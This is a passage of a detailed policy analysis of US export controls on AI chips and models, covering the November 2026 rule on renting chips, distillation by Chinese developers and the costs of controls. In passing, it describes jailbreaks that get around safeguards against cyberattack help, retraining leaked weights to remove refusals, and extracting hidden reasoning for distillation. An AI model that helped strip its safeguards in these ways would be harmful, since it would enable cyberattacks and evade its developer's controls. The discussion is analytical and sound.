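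There is also good reason to expect a small gap even where chips matter a great deal, because it takes less computing power to follow than to lead. A developer that comes second can read published research, skip experiments that others have shown to fail, and train its model on a stronger model's answers. With a tenth of the chips, it might repeatedly match the best model from a few months earlier without ever being able to produce the next one first.

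Some of the chips behind the Chinese models should not have been in China. Grunewald reports that, according to Chinese financing documents, Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers inside the country. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, its Kimi models perform as well as they do partly because the controls were poorly enforced, and better enforcement might have left Moonshot further behind. This supports the controls only if the United States can enforce them.

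A benchmark also tests a single copy of a model, whereas a country's stock of chips determines how many copies it can run. A developer with few chips may have an excellent model and still be unable to serve many customers, run large teams of AI agents or test many ideas for the next model. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. A chip shortage would help explain this, though lower prices in China could too.

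Three things would be much better evidence of failure than a small gap. Chinese developers might regularly release the world's best models first while using a fraction of American computing power, which would mean that chips hardly matter. The price of smuggled chips might collapse to the ordinary market price, which would mean that anyone in China could get them. Chinese factories might also produce enough competitive chips to make imports unnecessary. None of this had happened by early December 2026. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports, but mainly because official Nvidia sales had stopped. That comparison also uses the chips' rated speed, which may overstate how well Huawei's chips perform in real use.

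The value of a few months' delay depends on what Washington wants from it. In cybersecurity, six months might give American companies time to use the stronger model to find and repair security weaknesses before rivals have anything comparable. The same delay would be of little use to a military planner who wanted to stop China from ever having a given ability.

### Licensed sales since January 2026

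Washington made the controls harder to judge by loosening them in January 2026, when BIS began reviewing sales of chips such as the H200 to China case by case. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and it has about twice the computing speed of Huawei's best chip.

Besides its security and testing conditions, the January rule protects American buyers. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, an exporter has to certify that its sales to China will not leave fewer chips for customers in the United States. The exporter must consider whether those customers would wait longer for their orders, and whether the Chinese order would use factory capacity that could have made chips for them. BIS did not explain how to determine this. When factories are running at full capacity, almost any large order could delay another, so this requirement could block most sales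 or none, depending on how strictly it is interpreted.

Few of these chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres so far. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, compared with the hundreds of thousands in storage in Hong Kong. That is about 6% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. China's own import restrictions appear to have limited the trade more than American licensing did. If Beijing relaxed those restrictions, China's computing power could grow quickly without anyone breaking US law. A smaller gap between American and Chinese models would then be a result of American policy rather than a failure to enforce it.

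### How renting got round the controls

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the AI computing power available to China. One rental company, Megaspeed, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. It installed them in data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It bought more than three times as many chips as mainland China has received under the new licences.

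This was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Megaspeed met that test on paper because it was a Singaporean company. But Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as security, and New York Times reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees. Chinese developers did not need to own the chips to use them, but the chip controls depended on who owned them.

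Lawyers had been expecting a rule on renting chips, which Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* called "long-awaited". The rule was issued on 16 November, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), and was still in force in early December.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or moves them between or within foreign countries, must get a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will provide significant computing power to a company from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. As with chip sales, a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. The rule also covers indirect access, such as through an intermediary.

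BIS could restrict renting by regulating the chips, without directly reversing its old opinion that cloud computing is not an export. The law already treats a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a kind of transfer. A data centre in Thailand that bought its chips for local customers therefore needs a licence before it starts supplying significant computing power to a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster point out that this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export. They add that building the American chips into a foreign machine does not avoid the requirement, although US controls usually ignore small amounts of American content in foreign goods.

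BIS reviews applications case by case. On paper, this is more lenient than the presumption of denial that still applies to sales of the strongest chips to China. A Chinese company might therefore be allowed to rent chips that it would almost certainly not be allowed to buy.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed that BIS used for its earlier national caps. That is about 760 H100s, using the conversion in Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). A B300 is about three and a half times as fast as an H100 on Somala and Bye's figures, so a little over 200 B300s would reach the threshold. They would fill about three of Nvidia's standard 72-chip racks.

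The threshold is low for a rule aimed at advanced models. Under the assumptions used earlier for training times, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But BIS also wants to restrict running advanced models, which takes far fewer chips than training them. A low limit also makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from many small rentals. For the same reason, BIS adds together the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share work and data as one system.

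A Chinese company can still rent a smaller amount of computing power from each of several unconnected data centres. That would be awkward for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work well for answering customers' questions, which separate machines can do independently. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move towards training models at home and running them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of its analysis.

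BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next. It argued that they do not threaten national security in the same way. The exemption spares a large and ordinary part of the business of companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. But it also means that data centre operators have to know what their customers are running as well as who they are, because chips used to rank videos could be switched to training a language model.

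Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". For a business that must keep buying new chips, losing access to American suppliers could be worse than a fine. Chips already in transit when the rule took effect can still be delivered until 21 December, under certain conditions.

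Five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) now face a licence requirement for advanced AI chips, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries are exempt, provided that the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor needs one. The American company would still need a licence if it planned to rent significant computing power to Alibaba, because that part of the rule applies worldwide. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

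**Chip foundries.** A Chinese company that cannot buy or rent enough Nvidia chips might design its own and have a foreign factory, or foundry, make them. An earlier rule required foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled AI chips unless BIS recognised the designer or suitable evidence showed otherwise. The November rule removes some ways to overcome that presumption when the designer or its parent company is in a country where AI chips need a licence. BIS wanted more oversight of companies that go to third countries for advanced manufacturing.

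### Is it a "logical extension"?

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the control on renting chips a "logical extension" because a company that needs a licence to buy a chip could otherwise rent one to train the same models. On that view, the earlier rules left a gap by not covering rentals.

The comparison between renting and selling chips is not exact, because the owner of a rented chip can monitor how much a customer uses, cut off access the same day and hand over records if Washington insists. Nobody outside China can do any of this once a chip is there. Rental licences could be limited to customers who accept close monitoring, which case-by-case review allows.

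BIS did not extend this reasoning to models, although one could argue that if using a chip over the internet amounts to having it, using a model that way amounts to having the model. It removed the controls on model weights in the same rule, and the 12-million-point threshold does not apply to a Chinese customer's subscription to an American chatbot.

### Can BIS enforce it?

The rule had large effects within days, mostly because companies did more than it required. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers of Nvidia chips told cloud companies they would supply nothing if any of the computing power went to Chinese customers. Nvidia's own limit had been half of a customer's chips, and the rule allows rentals below the threshold. Thousands of B300s came up for resale, and their rental prices had fallen by about 7% in a month. By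 early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. China has threatened countermeasures.

This kind of caution works on companies with reputations to lose, but the smuggling cases typically involve obscure companies that ordered and received far more chips than they had any obvious use for. A firm in Bangkok reportedly took delivery of about $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred. When Nvidia named eight data centres that it had visited to check on Megaspeed's servers, two of the operators denied having any. If the manufacturer has trouble verifying where servers are, officials will have more trouble finding out who is using them remotely from another country, through which reseller and for what purpose.

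The rule's "knowledge" requirement adds to the difficulty. BIS tells exporters, foundries and data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any indirect Chinese ownership. But an exporter depends on what the data centre tells it, and the data centre depends on what its own customer tells it. If that customer gives a false answer, everyone else may be able to plead ignorance. BIS has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion, saying they could face import restrictions and tighter controls on their own chip purchases.

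BIS officials will be enforcing a text written elsewhere in the government. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Parts of the text may invite a legal challenge. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the text's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". If BIS accused a company over those rentals, the company could reply that it had relied on the bureau's own published opinions.

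The choice of countries is also open to question. The evidence for including Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia is fairly strong, since the big smuggling cases and odd trade figures involve them. None of the cases or figures described above involves Brazil. Smugglers can also move to countries not on the list, and BIS can add those only after it notices the trade.

The United States itself may be the largest gap in the controls. Nanos and colleagues believe that more smuggled chips pass through it than through any other country. They also point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The rule applies to exporting chips or moving them within a foreign country, and these chips would stay in the United States.

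If the rule does cut off most rented chips, 2027 should show how much the chip controls matter better than the present three-month gap does. Chinese developers would lose a large part of their computing power on a known date, and if they depend on it, their next models should fall further behind or arrive later. Growing sales of H200s or a jump in Huawei's output could hide the effect. If neither happened and the gap stayed at three months, it would be much harder to argue that restricting chips holds back Chinese models.

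## What is the case for controls that go beyond chips?

People who want the United States to control AI models as well as chips argue that a rival can use a finished model in place of chips, that some models are dangerous whatever hardware the user owns, and that Chinese companies are already copying American models. These arguments support different rules, but none supports requiring a licence for every foreigner who wants to use a chatbot.

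### A model in place of chips

Companies buy AI chips to train and run models, so a company that can get a finished model needs far fewer chips. A year after the first chip controls, CNAS's *The Cloud Can Solve America’s AI Problems* (2023) warned that people who could not buy chips could steal a dangerous model or adapt an open one.

On the figures used earlier, a developer with 10,000 H100s needs about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, and anyone who obtains the trained model's weights skips all of that computation. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model fits on thirteen of them. Two standard eight-chip servers, which fit in the back of a van, can therefore run a copy.

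Chips still matter after a leak, because a country would need far more than two servers to use the model throughout its economy or its army. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) therefore recommends tighter chip controls alongside new measures on models. The Next Web argues that if smuggling undermines the chip controls, denying access to models becomes "the critical second layer". Smuggling also makes leaked weights more useful by supplying chips to run them on.

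This is a good argument for licensing the export of closed weights. Anyone who receives the weights keeps the model's full capability permanently, while a subscriber gets one answer at a time from an account the developer can close whenever it likes.

Very heavy use is a harder case, because a Chinese software company that gave most of its programming work to an American model would in effect be renting American chips, and BIS now requires a licence for renting at large scale. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) suggests controls on "what queries can be run, at what scale and by whom". The substitution argument might justify limiting bulk use by Chinese companies, but it would not justify stopping a student in Jakarta from getting help with an essay.

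The argument applies most strongly to open weights, which give everyone the whole model for free, but a licence requirement can hardly restrict them.

### Models that are dangerous in themselves

A hacker may need only one good model and a few chips, or no chips if they can use the model through an online account. CNAS warns that Chinese models with the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would make Chinese intrusions faster, easier to scale and harder to detect. Its examples are the Chinese groups Volt Typhoon, which gained a lasting foothold in American critical infrastructure, and Salt Typhoon, which broke into major American telephone companies.

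The Commerce Department acted on such a danger in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the department cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. They doubt that export controls can stop advanced AI from spreading, and prefer better regulation at home.

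This argument supports strict licensing of the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities, even if its safeguards work, because someone who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. It supports restrictions on online access only for as long as the safeguards are unreliable. If they work, a foreign subscriber can use the model for ordinary tasks but gets little help with an attack.

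Just Security argues that leading models can probably produce, in a single answer, technical information that is already restricted by American export rules, including the State Department's rules on weapons. Congress and the agencies designed those rules for one known party sending particular information to another, so they fit badly when a model writes new answers on demand for people its developer may never identify. The narrowest remedy would be to make models refuse requests for restricted information, without limiting their other uses.

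The argument also concerns particular skills, so it gives no reason to control a large model that lacks them. A criminal in Ohio can do as much harm with a hacking model as one in Romania, but export controls sort people by location and nationality. Defenders of the controls can answer that American police can arrest the Ohio criminal but have little hope of arresting a foreign intelligence officer. That justifies treating hostile states differently, but it is a weaker reason for shutting out everyone who isn't American, including allied companies and agencies that would use the same model to find and fix their own weaknesses.

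### Stolen and copied models

A rival that stole a model's weights would get the model without paying to develop it. *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump directed the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign theft. But export licensing would not stop a thief. Weights need good security wherever they are stored, and most American developers store them in the United States, where no export has taken place. The AI Diffusion Rule's security standards applied to weights stored abroad. The risk of theft would justify similar standards at home, but they would have to come from another kind of law.

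Developers can distil a model using only its answers, without hacking into anything. CNAS describes four ways to use a stronger model: to write training material, to reveal its step-by-step reasoning for the weaker model to imitate, to remove errors from existing data, and to grade the weaker model's work during training. Even a small number of answers can be useful. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and built 10,750 examples for further training of one of Alibaba's models.

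American developers say that companies have done this on a far larger scale. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimates that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. CNAS says that even a third of that total would be larger "by orders of magnitude" than the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for its R1 model. On these figures, a third would be 8 to 21 times as large. That is still a lot more, but Lambert's estimate assumes long exchanges, of roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens each.

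The US government made its own accusations in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on distillation that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

Some details of the advisory are odd. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download. These oddities do not refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to be cautious about the details.

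In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce denies that Chinese companies distilled American models and argues that distillation is common in both countries. Moonshot says Kimi K3 came from its own innovations.

**How much does copying explain?** A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up so far. Two people who know Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. CNAS says the question is hard to settle because a proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. Outsiders don't have that data, and the test could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding than in abstract puzzles, which could be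 because their developers copied American models' coding or because they concentrated on skills that customers pay for.

Some better evidence appeared in November, when Z.AI did not release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, as planned. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, which suggests that copying matters. However, the claim comes from one anonymous source, and Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same week. Moonshot seems to worry mainly about chips. It expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad.

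Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in April 2026 that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can look comparable on selected benchmarks, Asia Times reports. If he is right, the three-month gap between the best Chinese and American models understates the American lead, because the gap is based on benchmark scores. Kratsios also warned that people who distill a model can strip out its safeguards, according to ASIS International.

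Chinese military researchers have used distillation too, though often with old models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. In one, an army cyber-warfare unit had GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model for use inside military networks. A control on today's strongest models would not have prevented that work. Neither would a control on weights, because the researchers used only the model's answers.

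The copying argument would justify checks on customers who buy access in very large volumes, limits on suspicious patterns of requests, and penalties for companies that lie about who they are. It gives no reason to restrict ordinary customers, who cannot train a rival model on a few hundred answers. The checks would have to work nearly every time, because once one Chinese company has copied a skill and published its model's weights, the others can copy the skill from that model. Chip controls would also help. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, citing Anthropic, notes that large-scale copying still takes substantial computing power.

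### What Washington has done about distillation

So far the government has mostly shared information and made threats. In his April memorandum, NSTM-4, Kratsios promised to tell companies what the government knew, help them improve their defences and "explore a range of measures" against foreign copiers. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments, and sent a formal message to Beijing (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander". Lawfare criticised the memorandum for leaving out what it considers Washington's best tool, the chip controls.

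Commerce officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within days Kratsios publicly accused the company of covert copying. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for Chinese companies whose copying amounted to theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). BIS was also investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies were using advanced American chips, but an official described talks about adding Moonshot to the list as preliminary (Schwartz, in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*).

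By mid-October the government had put no Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). Developers have had to do the practical work. Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, which can draw out the model's hidden reasoning. In their September advisory, the security agencies also recommended that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers to make the copied data less valuable. This could harm honest customers suspected by mistake.

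Putting a laboratory that copies AI models on the Entity List might achieve less than it seems, because BIS has not treated answering requests over the internet as an export. CNAS says American companies might still be free to serve a listed laboratory. It proposes that the president use emergency economic powers, first to sanction the resellers that hide Chinese customers and to ban AI services to the laboratories that copy. If the copying continued, the government would freeze those laboratories' assets. Bills in Congress would add more powers.

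### What should trigger a control?

A broad rule needs a test for when a licence is required. The test could depend on how much compute was used to train a model, what the model can do, who wants it or what they want it for.

Suppose a small American company trains a closed model with 3 × 10^25 operations, under a third of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold, and the model finds and exploits software flaws as well as any on sale. This is plausible. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) reports that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, so a capability that once took 10^26 operations would take 3 × 10^25 about fourteen months later.

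The company has three possible customers. A French security firm wants the model's weights, a Brazilian bank wants to use the model over the internet to test its own systems, and a Chinese laboratory wants to copy the model through a reseller's account.

| Trigger | French firm | Brazilian bank | Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Tested hacking ability | Caught | Caught | Caught |
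| Identity of the user | Allowed | Allowed | Caught only if the company sees through the reseller |
| End use | Allowed, unless the company knows of a harmful plan | Allowed | Caught once its requests give it away |

The compute trigger misses this model, for the efficiency reasons given earlier. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would catch it, along with many models that cannot hack anything. Developers could still apply the rule before they start training.

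A test of **hacking ability** covers the model but treats all the customers alike. The bank is paying for the same skill that makes the model dangerous, since finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. One reply is that the test only decides which models need a licence, and BIS can then approve the bank. BIS would also have to decide whether to test the model with its safeguards on. That would make sense for online access but would be a mistake for weights, because the recipient can remove the safeguards.

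Rules based on identity are easy to evade online. CNAS describes a trade in "transfer stations", resellers that pass requests from blocked users to American models under other people's names. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and one reseller openly lists the cost of getting banned among its business expenses. Customers can also run routing software themselves, which leaves no outside company for investigators to question. But resellers cannot hide the content of the requests, because the model has to process it. Developers could find more of the copying by sharing information with each other, but uncertainty about antitrust and privacy law has discouraged them.

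Identity checks work much better for model weights than for online access. A developer sends weights to a few recipients and can investigate each one for weeks. Sorting millions of online users by nationality is harder. In June, Anthropic had to withdraw two models from everyone because it could not tell in real time which users were foreign.

**End use** is closest to what Washington cares about, but it is hard to identify. A request to find flaws in a bank's login page reads the same whether it comes from the bank or an attacker. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told senators that companies have to trade off preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. Privacy promises also limit what developers can see. Amazon, which offers Claude to its own cloud customers, guarantees that it will not share their requests or the answers with the model's developer. A company can still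 watch for patterns over time, or ask a customer to prove that it owns the system it wants to attack, but not once it has handed over the model's weights.

Chatham House argues that rivals would find several layers of control much harder to evade than one, but the benefit depends on how the rule combines its triggers. If BIS tested only models above a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, it would never test the one in this example. The rule would need to cover any model above that threshold **or** above a set level of hacking ability. To avoid testing every small model, BIS could start with those that developers sell for security work or that do unusually well on public coding benchmarks. The French firm could then receive the weights under a licence with security conditions, and the bank could have online access after proving that it owned its systems. The company would still have to detect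 the Chinese laboratory from its requests.

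## What is the case for restraint?

People who argue for restraint mostly accept that the United States should keep some technology from China, but they object that a badly chosen control can cost American companies a great deal while denying a rival very little. Congress had the same worry when it passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act requires officials deciding which emerging technologies to control to consider their development abroad, the effect of a control on their development at home, and whether it would limit their spread (50 U.S.C. 4817). Officials must also invite public comment. The statute sets no minimum standard for any of these factors, so officials can impose a control that does badly on one of them.

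Commerce first asked for comments in November 2018. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sent a letter about AI, *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019), and published a fuller statement a year later, Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Flynn recommended strict controls on chipmaking equipment and no new controls on general AI software. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the President, also favoured controls on hardware, especially chipmaking equipment, according to the law firm MassPoint. Cremean applied the three statutory considerations after several years of chip controls and was less enthusiastic about hardware controls than Flynn. Cremean concluded that controls on AI hardware might have small short-term benefits and that most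 controls on AI software would not work.

### Development abroad

An export control does the most harm to a rival that has no other supplier. By Flynn's figures, companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made about 94% of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2020. The lithography machines he used as his example came from a single company, which sold a few dozen a year at $116 million each and could not keep up with orders. Flynn thought AI chips were "not yet a promising target", because China would respond to a chip ban by making its own chips if it could still buy the machines.

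His example was the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. By his account, US controls stopped Intel from shipping Xeon processors for it in 2016, China used processors of its own design instead, and less than a year and a half later it was the fastest computer in the world. That timeline conflicts with a *Wired* article Flynn cites, which reported on the record-breaking machine in June 2016. Designing a processor takes years, so Chinese engineers must have started on theirs well before any ban that year. The ban may still have helped them, since Flynn says it brought the Chinese industry hundreds of millions of dollars that Intel would otherwise have earned.

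There is better evidence that controls stimulate Chinese research. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 American rule on goods with possible military uses in China. BIS had proposed to control 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 after public comments. This let the researchers compare Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only the ones BIS dropped. The first group increased its research spending by 49% and its patent applications by 41% relative to the second. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in those technologies.

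Supporters of controls can cite the same study. The affected firms imported about 90% less of the controlled goods from the United States and 55% less from all countries combined, so other countries replaced only part of what the firms had lost. Patents also measure effort better than success. The two groups of firms were not perfectly matched, because one of BIS's reasons for dropping a product was that China could buy it elsewhere.

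Events since 2022 support Flynn's advice to control the machines more than his doubts about controlling chips. Washington restricted both at once, and China invested heavily in its own chip industry, as he had predicted. But without the best machines, Huawei is producing only about a twenty-fifth as much AI computing power as Nvidia this year. Cremean quotes Tudor Brown, a former director of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, who expected the controls to slow China down "for two to five years, not 10". Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei will stay about four years behind until 2030 falls within that range. That is a long delay for anybody who expects AI to transform warfare by 2030, though it would be modest in an ordinary industry.

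Flynn's case against controlling AI software was about a different kind of software from today's leading models. In 2020 the term mostly meant free code libraries, which he compared to a machine shop where anyone could make specialised tools, each good for one narrow job. He thought it reasonable to control trained systems with military uses, but said existing rules already covered them. A leading model today fits neither group, because its developer has already trained it, at great expense, and it can do many kinds of work, such as translating a contract or looking for flaws in a bank's software.

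Flynn also argued that companies would not help to enforce a control on software they wanted everyone to have. That is still true of open-weight models. But developers of closed models guard their weights for commercial reasons, as he said sellers of specialised software did. His argument is therefore much stronger against controls on published code and open weights than against controls on closed weights.

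Cremean's main example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It appeared to match American models although DeepSeek had trained it on less powerful chips. The best Chinese open model is now about three months behind the best American models on public sale, so a foreign customer who cannot get an American model can get one that is nearly as good for most purposes.

Supporters of controls reply that American developers have a longer lead in cybersecurity, where it may matter most, and that Chinese developers made some of their progress by copying American models. If officials counted copied abilities as independent foreign development, a rival could weaken the case for a control by evading it. DeepSeek is also an awkward example for opponents of chip controls because, as Cremean acknowledges, it stocked up on advanced Nvidia chips before October 2022, and it has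 said that a shortage of computing power is its main obstacle.

### The effect on development at home

Chip companies fund new products with revenue from current ones. Before the controls tightened, China bought 31.4% of the world's semiconductors, and American companies supplied 53.4% of what it bought, according to figures Cremean cites. American sales to China were therefore about a sixth of the world market. Critics of the controls warn of a "death spiral" in which lost sales lead to less research, worse products and still fewer sales.

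Early estimates of the cost were very rough. The think tank ITIF (2019) projected that overly restrictive controls on emerging technologies could cost American companies between $14.1 billion and $56.3 billion in exports over five years and threaten 18,000 to 74,000 jobs. It made this projection before Commerce had decided which technologies to control.

Much better evidence comes from *Securing Technological Leadership*, a 2024 study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese companies and institutions to one of three lists: the Entity List, a list of military end users, and a list of buyers whose legitimacy BIS could not verify. They then used a database of business relationships to find those buyers' American suppliers. Their share-price analysis covers 250 such events, affecting 156 suppliers, between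 2010 and 2022. For each event, they estimated how the supplier's shares would have moved without the announcement and compared that with the actual movement from ten days before the announcement to twenty days after.

The shares fell by 2.5% relative to the estimate, mostly within the first few days. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value as a result. Multiplying that loss by the 156 suppliers gives the study's total of about $130 billion.

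This figure adds up losses from many separate listings of particular Chinese buyers over a dozen years, and the October 2022 chip rule is not one of the events counted. Other authors have often misdescribed it. Cremean presents it as the result of the chip rule, and CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* attributes the loss to "the new controls". There is also less independent evidence than the number of citations suggests. CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, which Cremean also cites on the costs, relies on the same study for its finding that American firms were not finding new buyers.

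Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, which can change. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value after DeepSeek released R1, and later regained more than that. The study's results from company accounts and customer records are therefore more useful. They come from comparing affected suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China.

| What changed for the American suppliers | Estimated effect |
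|---|---|
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Number of employees | Down 6.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of its average |
| Cash flow | Down by a fifth of its average |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Relationships ended with Chinese customers that were not on the lists | Up 50–75% |
| New relationships with Chinese customers | Down 60–68% |

Suppliers dropped customers they could legally have kept, probably because they feared those customers would resell to a listed company or soon be listed themselves. Over the next three years, they did not make up for the loss with new customers in the United States or in friendly countries. Banks also lent them less and charged them more. This is good evidence that export controls hurt the companies that make the controlled technology. It is weaker evidence for the "death spiral", because the suppliers cut jobs but did not significantly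 cut capital spending. Capital spending is not the same as research, however.

Supporters of chip controls have a good reply for the AI market. The suppliers in the study struggled to find new customers, but demand for AI chips has exceeded supply in recent years. BIS's January 2026 condition that sales to China must not leave fewer chips for American buyers would be unnecessary if chips were plentiful. While they are scarce, a company that cannot sell a chip to Alibaba can sell it to another buyer, and loses at most the difference in price. This reply will weaken if supply catches up with demand.

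The government can also offset some of the damage. Crosignani and colleagues suggest combining controls with policies that raise demand at home, and point to the CHIPS Act of 2022, which authorised $280 billion for domestic research and manufacturing. They also cite two theoretical papers by other economists. One shows in a model that comprehensive semiconductor restrictions could leave the country imposing them better off. The other argues that export controls may be a dominant country's best policy even if they destroy some value for its own companies.

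**Designing out American parts.** Controls can cost American suppliers sales in countries that Washington doesn't want to restrict. US rules apply to many foreign products that contain American parts, usually when those parts make up at least 25% of the product, and to some that contain none but are made with American tools. Cremean explains that a foreign manufacturer may have to trace its supply chain many layers deep before it can sell to China. It may find it easier to buy a Japanese or European part, and may do so even before a rule applies if it expects one.

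There is clearer evidence that foreign competitors take American sales than that manufacturers redesign their products to avoid American technology. In the New York Fed study, the non-American suppliers of listed Chinese companies earned more revenue after the listings, and the effect was stronger for suppliers in countries allied with the United States. American technology is hard to design out of an advanced AI chip because the factories that can make one depend on American tools. A server company can replace an American cable or power supply, but its Nvidia chips will still be subject to US export controls.

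Models are much easier to replace than chips. A software company that pays for an American model over the internet can often switch to another one by changing a few lines of code, and it can keep both connections ready in case Washington changes the rules.

The cost of controlling models depends heavily on whether the government restricts the export of weights or foreign customers' access to the models. Developers of closed models earn money by selling access and seldom send anyone the weights, so a licence requirement for weights would cost them little. Restricting access would directly reduce their foreign sales.

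Flynn was more worried about researchers than about sales. More than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants, and the deemed export rule could keep many of them from working freely with American colleagues. He expected some of the best people to go elsewhere. He also thought controls on sharing research would damage the government's already poor relations with AI researchers. Many of them had protested in 2019 when a nonprofit laboratory withheld one of its models for fear of misuse.

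Flynn added that small companies would find compliance hardest. The AI Diffusion Rule gives some idea of the paperwork. It exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, but a company that wanted to use the exemption had to make the comparison itself, with help from BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department. If the comparison proved too difficult, the National Law Review noted, the company could ask BIS to decide.

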